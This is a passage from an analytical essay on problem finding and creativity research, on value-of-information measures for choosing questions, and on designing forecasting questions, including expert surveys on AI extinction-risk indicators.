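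A more serious problem is that some of the measures nearly score originality twice. A student who picks the lens, which hardly anyone else picked, will produce a drawing with an unusual subject, and critics who see 31 drawings in a row may call it original for that reason alone. The same applies to adding things that were not on the table. Touching and exploring the objects are less affected because they leave no direct trace in the drawing, and their correlations of 0.52 and 0.58 are just as high. But three of the six measures, including these two, depended entirely on the observer's notes, and nobody checked whether a second observer would have recorded the same behavior.

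Motivation may also explain why students who handled more objects made better drawings. The researchers did not control for motivation, intelligence or earlier achievement, and Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warned against concluding that handling many objects causes originality. They added that the result might hold only in a culture that prizes originality, as the art world of the 1960s did and many earlier ones did not.

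Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students and asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museum purchases. This gave them a measure of success that didn't depend on critics' opinions of a single drawing. According to Sawyer, those who had worked in a problem-finding way were far more successful, and eight of the 11 who had done so least had given up art. Sawyer doesn't say how many of the other 16 had also given up, so readers can't tell how strongly problem finding was related to staying in art. Again, the students who cared most about art may have been more likely both to explore and to stay.

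The results were less clear after 18 years. Csikszentmihalyi reports that some of the most promising students in the larger group he had tested were selling real estate or remodeling old houses, and one was a thriving plumbing contractor. Women at the school had scored higher than men on the creativity tests and impressed their teachers more, but none was known professionally, while at least half a dozen men were becoming established. He concluded that a person's creativity explains only part of a creative career, and began studying the dealers, critics and curators who decide what counts as creative work.

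Researchers who repeated the experiment got mixed results. Abdulla reports that Moore ran a version with 16 young writers and found a similar relation to originality. Brinkman used musical composition and found no significant difference between well-defined and ill-defined tasks. In 1976, Bouchard and Drauden used a method like the original one and found correlations from −0.45 to 0.65.

### Forty studies together

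*Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 6,649 participants, from young children to adults. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32.

A correlation of 0.22 means the two measures share about 5% of their variation. If both follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for problem finding has a 57% chance of being in the top half for creativity, and someone in the bottom half has a 43% chance. The 57% becomes 54% or 60% at the ends of the interval, and 68% with the art students' correlation of 0.54. The relation probably exists, but a teacher or employer who picked creative people by their problem-finding scores would often pick the wrong ones.

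Individual correlations also varied widely around the average, from −0.50 to 0.99. Abdulla's dissertation, which contains the full analysis, attributes nearly 99% of this variation to real differences between studies rather than chance. The 0.99 comes from a study of 2,636 people and is barely believable, since scores on many psychological tests correlate less than that when people retake the same test a week later. Leaving it out lowers the average only to 0.196. Small studies also gave systematically different results from large ones, which can happen when researchers do not publish weak findings, though there are other possible causes. The analysis treats 196 correlations as independent even though one study supplied 40 of them, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the published interval suggests.

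Abdulla and his colleagues found that the correlation varied with the field, the participants' age, and the aspect of divergent thinking (the ability to produce many different ideas) that researchers had scored. The average correlation was 0.36 in writing, 0.20 in art, 0.16 in science and mathematics, and 0.09 in social subjects, where the interval included zero. It was 0.30 for children, 0.11 for adolescents and 0.21 for adults. For divergent thinking, it was 0.29 when researchers scored originality and 0.15 when they scored flexibility. The participants' sex, the general type of creativity measure and the term researchers used for problem finding made no significant difference.

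Abdulla finds it surprising that problem finding correlates more strongly with creativity among children, because Patricia Arlin had proposed that problem finding is a stage of thinking that develops only after ordinary adult logic. But the result doesn't contradict Arlin, because a higher correlation means that the two scores are more closely related in children, not that children find problems better than adults do.

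Questions can be scored by quality or by number, and two studies conflict on which is related to divergent thinking. Arlin asked 60 female students to raise questions about a situation. The quality of their questions correlated with some kinds of divergent thinking, at 0.21 to 0.26, but the number of questions did not. Artley and colleagues repeated this with 84 students and found the reverse, a correlation of 0.47 for number and −0.07 for quality. This conflict is discouraging for anyone who wants to know whether people choose good questions rather than many questions.

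This evidence concerns creativity. The 40 studies compared problem finding with tests of divergent thinking, open-ended problem solving, personality questionnaires and judged products such as drawings, none of which measures wisdom. Nor can we infer how problem finding relates to wisdom from how each correlates with creativity. With a correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity, and a hypothetical 0.5 between creativity and wisdom, the correlation between problem finding and wisdom could be anything from about −0.73 to 0.95.

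### Simon's objection

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence who won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on decision making, thought the contrast between finding and solving problems was mistaken. He and Csikszentmihalyi argued about it in 1988 in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology*. Simon held that creative work, including the discovery of new problems, is "problem solving of a normal kind". In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, he proposes that the scientist simply is a problem solver and examines his own career to see whether this description fits.

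His evidence included a computer program called BACON, which he and his colleagues had built to rediscover scientific laws from data. BACON used a few simple rules. If two quantities rise together, look at their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, look at their product. Stop when a result stays constant. Suppose the program receives each planet's distance from the sun, D, and the time it takes to go around, P. Both rise together, so it computes D/P. That falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies again:

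(D/P) × (D²/P) = D³/P².

This number is the same for every planet. It is 1 for Earth, where D and P are both set at 1, and almost exactly 1 for Jupiter, where D is 5.2 and P is 11.86. The program has arrived at Kepler's third law, which Kepler took years to find.

Simon applied the same reasoning to the choice of problems. When the biochemist Hans Krebs had a new academic post, the problem he had to solve was designing a research program. He could do so with rules of thumb, such as using whatever advantage he had over other researchers. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, followed a different rule and watched for anything that violated his expectations. On this view, a discovered problem is the solution to an earlier, more general problem, "What should I work on?"

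Csikszentmihalyi replied in "Solving a Problem is Not Finding a New One". He wrote that BACON found regularities only because its programmers had chosen data they already knew to be regular and had given it the means to describe them. They had turned Kepler's discovered problem into a presented one. A bright high school student with the same table and the same rules could find the law too, and no one would call the student creative. Every academic who needs tenure has to design a research program, but few come up with one like Krebs's. Thousands of scientists knew the rule about watching for surprises, but Fleming was the one who bothered to inspect some leftover dishes.

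Csikszentmihalyi also pointed to graduate students, who arrive with 17 years of practice in solving problems but often can't find an interesting one for a thesis. He suggested that finding and solving problems might need unrelated or even opposite ways of thinking, but admitted that there was little hard evidence for this. He did not claim that a machine could never find problems, and wrote that a program would come closer if it developed its own rules, carried structures from one field to another, and ranked problems by interest and importance.

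Simon and Csikszentmihalyi were partly answering different questions. Simon asked what kind of process problem finding is, and he may well have been right that it is a search guided by rules of thumb. Csikszentmihalyi asked whether people who solve presented problems well will also find good ones. Chess and crosswords both involve problem solving, yet plenty of strong chess players are poor at crosswords. So even if Simon was right about the process, a test of problem solving could fail to measure the ability to find problems. His account also leaves most of problem finding unexplained, because the question "What should I work on?" gives so little guidance that the search depends almost entirely on the rules of thumb and on knowing when to use them.

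### When the solution shapes the problem

Both sides wrote as if a problem, once found, stays the same while somebody solves it. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber had argued that public policy problems do not stay the same. They called such problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of chess or chemistry, and the first property they listed was that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation.

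"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" uses poverty as an example. A planner who wants to describe the problem has to decide what to look at. If poverty means low income, she has to ask what causes it, and may look to the regional economy or to workers' lack of skills. If the cause is a lack of skills, she has to look at the schools. If she suspects poor health, she needs data on clinics and diet. Each explanation already implies a remedy, such as investment, training or medical care, and without some remedy in mind she can't tell which facts to collect. She can't finish stating the problem before she starts to solve it, because she learns what the problem is by considering what might be done about it.

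The same thing happens on a small scale in Ruth's kitchen, where the problem is overbuying if she is thinking of shorter shopping lists and spoilage if she is thinking of a new refrigerator. The art students also seem to have kept finding the problem while they were solving it. The measure most closely correlated with originality, at 0.61, was how far they departed from their own arrangement after they started drawing.

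This partly supports Simon's view, because it means finding and solving are not separate stages. But it weakens the idea that a wicked problem can ever be fully presented. A mayor who asks her staff to reduce poverty has given them a topic, and they will have to formulate the problem, even if they don't notice they are doing it. Two activities can be mixed in practice and still draw on different abilities, as reading music and moving the fingers do when a pianist plays.

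### One skill or two?

If finding and solving were a single skill, people's scores on the two would correlate about as highly as the tests allow. No test is perfectly reliable, and the highest correlation to expect between two measures of the same thing is

r = √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Abdulla collected 97 correlations between problem finding and open-ended problem solving. They averaged 0.20, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.37. Measurement error can lower the correlation between two tests of the same skill. If each test had a reliability of 0.6, they would correlate at only 0.6, so a correlation of that size would not be evidence of two skills. But for a single skill to produce an average of 0.20, two equally reliable tests would each need a reliability of about 0.20, which few psychologists would accept.

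This suggests that finding and solving problems are separate skills, but it isn't conclusive, because many of the tests also differed in subject and format. Someone may do well on one test and badly on another only because she knows more about social life than about geometry. Smilansky devised a task in 1984 that avoids this by using the same material for both skills. Participants first solve pattern puzzles from an intelligence test and then invent a new puzzle of the same kind. In a study by Runco and Okuda, 29 adolescents produced ideas both for problems they were given and for problems they had thought of themselves. Their scores on the two correlated moderately, and they had significantly more ideas for their own problems.

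Low correlations between problem finding and problem solving would also mean little if tests of problem finding did not correlate with one another. Reiter-Palmon, Mumford and colleagues describe a model in which problem construction is a first step in creative problem solving and people differ in their ability to do it. If this is a single ability, different measures of it should correlate. Among the art students, correlations between the six measures ranged from −0.11 to 0.56. Perhaps some of the measures were poor, or perhaps problem finding is several skills, as Abdulla's five processes would suggest.

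Okuda, Runco and Berger found in 1991 that the ability to find real-world problems predicted young people's creative accomplishments better than their other measures did. This is some evidence that finding and solving problems are separate skills. Cai and Hwang found that schoolchildren's abilities to solve and pose mathematical problems were much more closely linked in China than in the United States. The strength of the link may therefore depend on what schools teach. If training improved one ability without the other, that would also suggest that they are separate.

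A more decisive study would give several hundred people two tests of finding problems and two of solving them, built from the same material, and then follow them for some years. If finding and solving are separate skills, the tests of finding should correlate more highly with each other than with the tests of solving, and should predict later achievements that the tests of solving fail to predict. If all four correlate equally, Simon was right in practice as well as in theory, and a good test of solving would measure both.

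## What makes one question worth more than another

Arlin's study and Artley's replication both scored the quality of people's questions, so somebody had to judge which questions were good. Statisticians and economists instead try to calculate a question's worth from how probable each answer is and what somebody would do after hearing it. They call this the value of information and define it in two main ways, which can rank the same two questions in opposite orders.

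Suppose Nadia runs a café on an island and is thinking of buying a plot of land where a bridge to the mainland might one day arrive. Her target question, the larger question she wants to answer, is whether the county will build the bridge within five years. She puts the chance at 30%. She could also look into two cruxes, smaller questions whose answers would change that belief:

- **Crux A:** Will the council vote this month to pay for a survey of the seabed? She thinks a yes is 50% likely. It would raise her belief in the bridge to 50%, and a no would lower it to 10%.
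- **Crux B:** Will a construction firm sign a contract this month to build the bridge? She thinks a yes is only 2% likely. It would raise her belief to 95%, and a no would lower it slightly, to 28.7%.

Both answers will arrive before she has to decide about the land, but she has time to follow up only one.

### Counting in bits

One way to value a crux is by how much its answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the target. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability x is

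H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

Entropy is 1 bit when x is 50%, and it falls to zero as x approaches 0 or 1. The value of a crux is then

H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀),

where p is the probability of the target before the crux is answered, q is the chance that the answer is yes, p₁ is the probability of the target after a yes, and p₀ is its probability after a no. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use this definition to score questions written by language models. The four numbers have to fit together, because the average of the two later beliefs, weighted by their chances, must equal the present one: p = qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀. For Nadia's two cruxes, the formula gives

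A: 0.8813 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4690 = 0.147 bits

B: 0.8813 − 0.02 × 0.2864 − 0.98 × 0.8645 = 0.028 bits.

By this measure, A is worth about five times as much as B. A signed contract would nearly settle the matter, but Nadia will probably hear that nobody has signed one, which she already expects.

### What an answer is worth to a decision

The other definition counts only what the answer does for a decision. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, which applies the method to the Great Barrier Reef, traces it to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer at Harvard in 1961. Ronald Howard developed the idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966). Let M(x) be the expected payoff of the best available act when the target has probability x. The value of a crux is

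qM(p₁) + (1 − q)M(p₀) − M(p),

which is what Nadia can expect if she chooses after hearing the answer, minus what she can expect if she chooses now.

If she buys the land, she gains $40,000 if the county builds the bridge and loses $60,000 if it doesn't. If x is the probability that the county builds it, buying is worth 40x − 60(1 − x) = 100x − 60 in thousands of dollars, which is positive only when x is above 60%. She should not buy at her current 30%, or at the 50% or 10% that crux A could move her to, so crux A can't change what she does. Crux B has a 2% chance of raising her belief to 95%, where buying is worth $35,000, so crux B is worth 2% of $35,000, or $700.

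| | Crux A | Crux B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 50% | 2% |
| Belief in the bridge after a yes | 50% | 95% |
| Belief in the bridge after a no | 10% | 28.7% |
| Expected reduction in entropy | 0.147 bits | 0.028 bits |
| Expected gain to Nadia | $0 | $700 |

The ranking in the last row depends on the price of the land. If Nadia stood to gain $60,000 or lose $40,000, she would buy at any probability above 40%. Crux A would then be worth $5,000 and crux B $1,100, even though the bridge and her beliefs were unchanged. An answer can also be worthless because nobody can do anything useful with it. Resources for the Future's *Value of Science 105* gives the example of a system that predicts asteroid impacts, which would bring little benefit if nobody could respond effectively to an approaching asteroid.

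A question that is worth nothing alone may be worth asking alongside another, so someone who values questions one at a time will miss useful combinations. Suppose Nadia knows an engineer who is right three times in four about whether such bridges get built. If the engineer predicts a bridge, Nadia's belief rises from 30% to about 56%, which is still too low to buy, so this question is also worth $0. But if the council votes yes first, her belief is 50%, and the engineer's yes then raises it to 75%, where buying is worth $15,000. There is a 25% chance that both say yes, so the two questions together are worth $3,750, assuming the engineer's errors are unrelated to how the council votes.

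The two definitions suit different people. A local journalist who wants to understand the island's future, and has nothing to buy, would do better to follow crux A. *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) separates "disinterested" measures, for inquiry that requires no immediate action, from "situation-specific" ones, for cases where making the best decision matters more than believing the right hypothesis. But even disinterested inquiry can be treated as a decision. *Value of Information*, on the design of medical research, treats choosing a best estimate as a decision, with a loss for being wrong. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that the entropy measure equals the value of information to someone who only has to state a probability, and whose score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

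### Other measures give other rankings

Psychologists have proposed several more measures. Nelson compared them using an imaginary planet, Vuma, where 70% of the creatures are gloms and 30% are fizos. A visitor meets a creature and may ask one question to find out which kind it is. About 57% of gloms wear a hula hoop, and no fizos do. About 95% of gloms drink iced tea, and so do 56% of fizos.

Asking about the hula hoop is worth 0.281 bits, and asking about the tea is worth 0.158. Another measure, probability gain, is the increase in the visitor's chance of guessing correctly. If she asks nothing, she would guess "glom" and be right 70% of the time. A creature with a hula hoop is certainly a glom, but one without is equally likely to be either, so after asking about the hula hoop she is still right 70% of the time, and the probability gain is zero. The tea question leaves her about 80% sure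 whichever answer she gets, so its probability gain is 0.099.

Some disagreements arise because one of the measures is poor. Bayesian diagnosticity is based on how many times more likely an answer is under one hypothesis than under the other. If an answer rules out one hypothesis, this ratio is infinite, and so is the question's score, however rarely that answer comes up. Nelson's team classified about 500 people walking across a Californian campus, of whom 51% were men, to see which features would help an observer guess a passerby's gender. Asking about hair length led to a correct guess 93% of the time, compared with only 52% for asking about skirts. Yet the skirt question had infinite diagnosticity, because no man in the sample wore one.

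Nelson also simulated how often the measures conflict. They disagreed in 7% of trials when ranking two randomly generated questions, and in more than 99% when ranking 15. The second figure is so high partly because longer lists contain more pairs to disagree about, and partly because diagnosticity was among the measures. In an experiment with 148 usable responses, 32% of students ranked four questions exactly as entropy reduction does, 27% ranked them exactly as probability gain does, and none ranked them as diagnosticity does.

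The choice of measure also affects whether people seem to ask good questions. Baron, Beattie and Hershey asked participants to rate medical tests for a patient who might have any of three diseases. Participants gave positive ratings to tests that couldn't improve the chance of a correct diagnosis, which the researchers called "information bias". Nelson found that several of these tests did reduce uncertainty about the disease, so most of the bias disappears under an entropy measure. The instructions said the doctor could run only one test before treating the patient, which makes probability gain the more natural standard, but the participants were making an error only by that standard.

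Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of information in some decision problem. The absolute change in belief, which Nelson calls impact, is not valid, because its total depends on whether the information arrives all at once or in parts. Suppose a belief starts at 50%. Learning the truth at once moves it by 0.5. If a hint first moves it to 75% or 25%, the hint counts for 0.25 and learning the truth afterwards counts for another 0.375 on average, for a total of 0.625. Squared change totals 0.25 either way. But infinitely many measures are still valid, since any concave function that is zero at certainty is a valid measure of uncertainty.

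### The regress objection

These disagreements suggest a general objection to scoring people, or AI systems, on how well they choose questions:

1. Every score for a question is relative to a target question, to a decision and its payoffs, or to a judge whose beliefs the answer would change.
2. Somebody chose that target, decision or judge, and could have chosen badly.
3. A score for that choice would again be relative to a target, decision or judge.
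4. So however many scores an evaluator adds, at least one choice remains that none of them covers.

If this is right, no score measures how well someone chooses questions at every level. Nadia can find the best crux for her question about the bridge and still never ask whether she should be thinking about land at all when her café is losing money.

A question's value depends on who is judging it. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, two people exchange diagrams of what would change their minds about the same target, and the most valuable crux is different for each. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, found weak evidence of a similar split between AI experts and skilled general forecasters. Two people can differ in this way without either making an arithmetic mistake, because p, q, p₁ and p₀ are each person's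 own beliefs.

The objection doesn't make the scores useless. Given Nadia's beliefs and her decision, Crux B is worth $700 to her, whether or not she should be buying land. But a score for choosing questions that takes the target as given leaves out part of the skill it is meant to measure. The same gap matters less for the Brier score, which is meant to measure only how well someone answers.

### Stopping at what the agent wants

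One reply is that the regress ends at the agent's goals. Nadia cares about the contract because of the bridge, the bridge because of the land, and the land because she wants to leave her daughter a secure income. She doesn't want that for the sake of some further score. On this view, premise 3 fails at the top of the chain, because she can value every choice lower down by how much it helps her daughter.

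Target questions can be valued in the same way. Knowing for certain whether the county will build the bridge would be worth 30% of $40,000, or $12,000, since she would buy only if the answer was yes. If she works out that knowing whether the ferry company will cut its winter service would save her $20,000 in wages and stock, then the ferry question is the better target. A score that took the bridge question as given would not show this.

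To make that comparison, however, Nadia must already have the ferry on her list, and her goal doesn't put it there.

An evaluator faces a further difficulty because people want different things. To compare a hundred people, she must either find out what each one wants or assign everyone the same goal, such as "you own a café and want to provide for your daughter". Assigning a goal is reasonable and gives a fair test of everything below it, but it also presents participants with the most important part of the problem. So this reply can end the regress for Nadia, who has to stop somewhere and can reasonably stop at what she cares about, but not for the evaluator.

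### Averaging over many decisions

Another reply is to score a question over many decisions, so that its value doesn't depend on any single one. Frankel and Kamenica prove that, for measuring the value of information, every decision problem about a yes-or-no target is equivalent to a weighted collection of simple decisions. A simple decision is a choice between doing nothing and an act that is worthwhile only if the target's probability exceeds some threshold r. The act gains 1 − r if the target is true and loses r if it is false. Nadia's decision about the land is a simple decision with a threshold of 0.6 and the stakes multiplied by $100,000.

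Entropy is one such collection, in which the weight on threshold r is proportional to

1 / (r(1 − r)).

This weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 1% or 99%, so entropy gives the most weight to decisions that require near-certainty one way or the other. Weighting all thresholds equally gives a measure based on squared changes in belief, which corresponds to the Brier score.

With Nadia's stakes and equal weight on every threshold, crux A is worth an average of $2,000 and crux B about $430. This supports A as the better question for someone who doesn't yet know what decision she will face. But B is better for every threshold between about 48% and 95%. A bank that lends only on near-certain projects would be right to ignore the average. Choosing the weights means deciding which decisions matter, and the result makes that choice explicit but doesn't remove it.

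For some pairs of questions, the weights make no difference, and an evaluator can say which question is better without choosing any payoffs. Crux A would move Nadia's belief to 50% or 10%. Imagine a more thorough version, also equally likely to come out yes or no, that would move it to 60% or 0%. Whatever her threshold, she would do at least as well with the more thorough version. The statistician David Blackwell developed this kind of comparison in 1951, and it doesn't depend on a particular decision or starting belief.

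Blackwell's comparison leaves many pairs unranked, including A and B. It also compares only questions about the same target, so Nadia can't use it to decide whether to find out more about the bridge or about a lump in her neck. To average over targets as well as decisions, someone would have to list the targets and give each a weight.

### Letting later events judge

A third way to resist the regress is to score questions with an external measure. CruxBench, for example, scores a question by how far prices on a prediction market, where people bet on real events, move when the answer comes out. An advantage over human ratings is that a question can't score well merely by sounding clever. The score also doesn't depend on the evaluator's own opinion of the bridge, the council or the construction firm.

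But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a question was worth asking. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far an answer moves a belief, and its average over the possible answers equals the expected reduction in entropy. Crux B would score about 0.0006 bits if nobody signs a contract and 1.39 bits if somebody does, so in 98 cases out of 100 it would look like a waste of time. An evaluator has to average over many questions, and even then she learns more about the person who asked them than about any one question.

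Later events also don't settle which targets matter. CruxBench takes its targets from a betting site and leaves out sports, cryptocurrency and weather. That is sensible for its purpose, but a price movement can't show whether the event was worth betting on. Backtests that compare a choice of research questions with what later succeeded have the same limit, because someone has to define success. Later events can replace the judge in premise 1 of the objection, or at least replace one person's opinion with a market's, but someone still has to choose the target.

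None of these replies defeats the objection, but together they limit what it can show. Others can criticize an evaluator's score if she states her target and payoffs, checks whether the ranking holds under different ones, and waits to see what happens. If they think she chose the wrong target, they can propose another and run the test again. The test still doesn't measure how good she was at choosing the target.

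### Questions that the formulas cannot price

Like Savage's theory, both formulas start from a fixed list of possibilities, and the decision formula also needs a fixed list of acts. If a question changes either list, no one can correctly calculate its value before asking it, even when everyone accepts the target.

First, a question can add an option. Nadia's lawyer asks whether the owner would rent her the land with a right to buy it later. Suppose he would, and that the arrangement would earn her $20,000 if the county builds the bridge and cost her $5,000 if it doesn't. She currently puts the chance of a bridge at 30%, so the arrangement has an expected value of $2,500, more than three times the value of crux B. But while her list of acts contains only "buy" and "don't buy", the formula gives the lawyer's question a value of zero, because the answer changes neither the chance of a bridge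 nor the payoff of buying. Nadia could include renting in the calculation only if she had already thought of it, and by then she would already have most of the question's benefit.

The same difficulty affects states of the world that a person hasn't thought of, like the museum director's burst pipes. The essay on conditional forecasting describes a milder version, in which one person's diagram contains a crux that the other's lacks. It suggests trying the other person's structure with one's own probabilities. That may be a good way to find missing questions, but a person can calculate a question's value only after seeing it.

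A question can also change a belief before anyone answers it. In an example from the same essay, someone puts the chance of a target event at 10%. She then thinks of a related event and estimates how likely it is, and how likely the target would be if it did or didn't happen. Together, these estimates imply a 13% chance of the target. She has learned something about her own opinion without receiving any new information. The entropy formula doesn't measure this gain, because it assumes that p already equals qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀.

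A person can roughly estimate how much money the habit of asking such questions is worth. If Nadia has taken 20 decisions to her lawyer, and for three of them he found an option that saved her $6,000 each time, his advice has been worth an average of $900 per decision. That average can help her decide whether to pay his fee, but it doesn't show which question he should ask next, and it will mislead her if her next decision is unlike the earlier ones.

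Questions that change what a person wants raise a different problem, because the formula needs a single set of payoffs. Omar is about to accept a promotion, which he values at 10, over a job that leaves his evenings free, which he values at 6. He asks a retired colleague what she regrets. Her answer leads him to value the promotion at 5 and the evenings at 9, and he turns the promotion down. The question left him 4 worse off by his old values and 4 better off by his new ones, and the formula has no rule for choosing which values to use.

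One could answer that Omar's real preferences never changed and he was only uncertain about them. If he had suspected beforehand that there was a 20% chance he would be happier with free evenings, by a margin of 4, the conversation would have been worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, calculated as for any other source of information. This answer is plausible for many questions about taste, such as whether one would enjoy living by the sea, but less plausible if the conversation gave Omar a new concern. In that case there was no hidden fact about his preferences to be uncertain about, and whether he was wise to ask depends on which of his two sets of values should count.

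## Designing forecasting questions, by people and by language models

Nadia's question, whether the county will build the bridge within five years, would cause arguments in a forecasting tournament. One forecaster might count a bridge that is still unfinished on the last day, while another might count it only once it opens to traffic. To prevent this, organizers give each question a closing date, a source for deciding the answer, and resolution criteria, which state exactly what counts as a yes. Her question could become "Will a road bridge between the island and the mainland open to public traffic by December 31, 2031, according to the county's transport department?"

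A carefully worded question can still miss what the asker meant. *Best practices*, a guide for question writers, gives the example of whether an incident in the South China Sea, which several countries claim, will kill anyone by 2018. If a battleship accidentally runs over a fishing boat, the answer is yes, though the asker was presumably worried about war. Another example is whether a government will nationalize an AI lab. If the United States took over Ford to protect car manufacturing, the answer might technically be yes, because Ford has a division that researches self-driving cars. A writer can add conditions to exclude such cases, but each condition may also exclude something the asker would have cared about.

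### Rigor and relevance

Tournaments need questions that close soon, because organizers can't measure a forecaster's accuracy until the outcomes are known. From 2011 to 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues took part in a tournament for the US intelligence services and identified people, now known as superforecasters, who were much more accurate than the rest. Most research of this kind covers events no more than two years away, but governments often care most about events that are decades away and hard to define.

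Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call this a trade-off between rigor and relevance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on threats to human survival. A question about an engineered pandemic in 2045 obviously matters, but its answer would come too late to help anyone. A question about next year's laboratory accidents can be answered much sooner, but people can disagree about whether it has any bearing on the pandemic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same difficulty with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can. Nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on its arrival, so the article recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. It notes that whether skill at forecasting these milestones carries over to more distant events is an open problem.

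Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio of questions whose weaknesses offset one another. It includes a cluster of short-term questions, each linked to the same distant event in a different way. In 2015, experts suggested three early signs of a scenario in which AI disrupts office work by about 2040. The researchers had asked for signs that correlated strongly with the scenario but weakly with each other, because a second sign that always appears with the first adds little information.

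Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can settle soon. Organizers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts another team's median answer. Organizers can score the predictions within days, even when the question is about a pandemic 25 years away. The method also works for opinions, such as which forecasting questions are most worth asking. But a team can also score well by predicting a mistake that both teams make. If neither team sees why a question matters, both will rate it low and score well. Karger and colleagues accept that such scores are imperfect, and would trust them only if they turn out to reduce noise or bias in forecasts or to predict measurable events.

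Some people think forecasters have concentrated too much on rigor. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), experts rated possible research questions, and the question of which targets matter for practical, near-term decisions came third in importance. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* names two obstacles to wider use of forecasting methods, relevance and cost. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury complains that forecasters debate the definitions of words for weeks but spend far less time finding out what organizations need to know.

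### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues, a team at the Forecasting Research Institute that included Karger and Tetlock, developed a method called conditional trees to try to measure relevance. A tree starts from the probability of a distant event and branches at earlier events that would raise or lower it. The distant event they studied was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which they defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

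The researchers first interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then named an event that could happen by about 2030 and would make extinction look more likely, and gave a new estimate assuming that event happened. The interviewer usually repeated this for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, to get a series of increasingly strong warning signs. Anyone who supplied one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

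The interviewees described events loosely, and a team of writers turned their descriptions into 75 questions. One expert imagined AI denying many people control of their own lives in some administrative domain, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question resolves as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do at least one of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age adults from taking part in a national election. These thresholds make the question much easier to settle, but the answer no longer depends on how anyone responds, which was part of what worried the expert.

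Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers picked 11 for a longer survey, most of them for their high scores. The forecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 11, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Like Nadia's, these estimates have to be consistent with each other. Someone who puts extinction at 1% can't also think that an event with a 20% chance would raise it to 10%, because that alone would make extinction 2% likely. The forecasters often made this mistake at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise.

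The researchers used the final estimates to calculate how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each question would remove on average. Nadia's crux about the seabed survey would score 17% on this scale. For comparison, the forecasters also rated ten popular questions about AI from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two websites where the public makes predictions. The researchers later added two of their own questions that had failed the one-minute filter, bringing the number from the interviews to 13. The table lists some of the results.

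| Event | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the world's response has not reduced the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
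| By 2030, an AI passes the Turing test set out in a well-known bet | Platform | 0.27% |
| By 2040, machines match human intelligence | Platform | 0.14% |
| By 2030, AI makes over $1 million of purchases a year by itself | Interviews | 0.02% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those resolving after 2030, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

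### How much the ninefold difference means

The comparison favored the interview questions in two ways. McCaslin and colleagues chose the platform questions for their popularity, and people often like a question because its subject interests them, whether or not it helps predict anything else. The interview questions had mostly passed a filter based partly on the judgments of the same eight people who later rated them. So the ninefold difference is between the better interview questions and well-liked platform questions, and the average for all 75 might be lower. However, the filter was not very good, since it rejected the highest-scoring question of all, which was about AI killing over a million people.

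With so few forecasters, one person can also change a result. The average of 3.55% for the question about AI cutting people off comes mostly from one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Extinction after this event therefore has a probability of 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of this forecaster's total estimate of the risk, and the question removed 25% of their uncertainty. Without this forecaster's answers, the question's average falls to about 0.5%, and the advantage of the interview questions shrinks from ninefold to roughly sixfold. The difference is still large, but no individual question scored significantly higher than any other.

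The scores also depend on people's predictions of how they would change their own minds. The first questions don't resolve until 2030, so nobody can yet compare these predictions with what the forecasters actually come to think. There is some reason to doubt them. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up the next year, one forecaster's estimate of the extinction risk rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%, though neither had seen any of the listed events happen. Most of the survey's questions would have moved the average forecaster less than that.

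A separate group of 11 experts rated the questions differently. They put the risk of extinction at 16.8% on average, against the superforecasters' 0.25%. Their most informative question was whether the world would still lack a safe and highly capable AI system in 2070. It removed 14.7% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.4% of the superforecasters'. Only four to six experts rated each question, so this difference could be partly due to chance.

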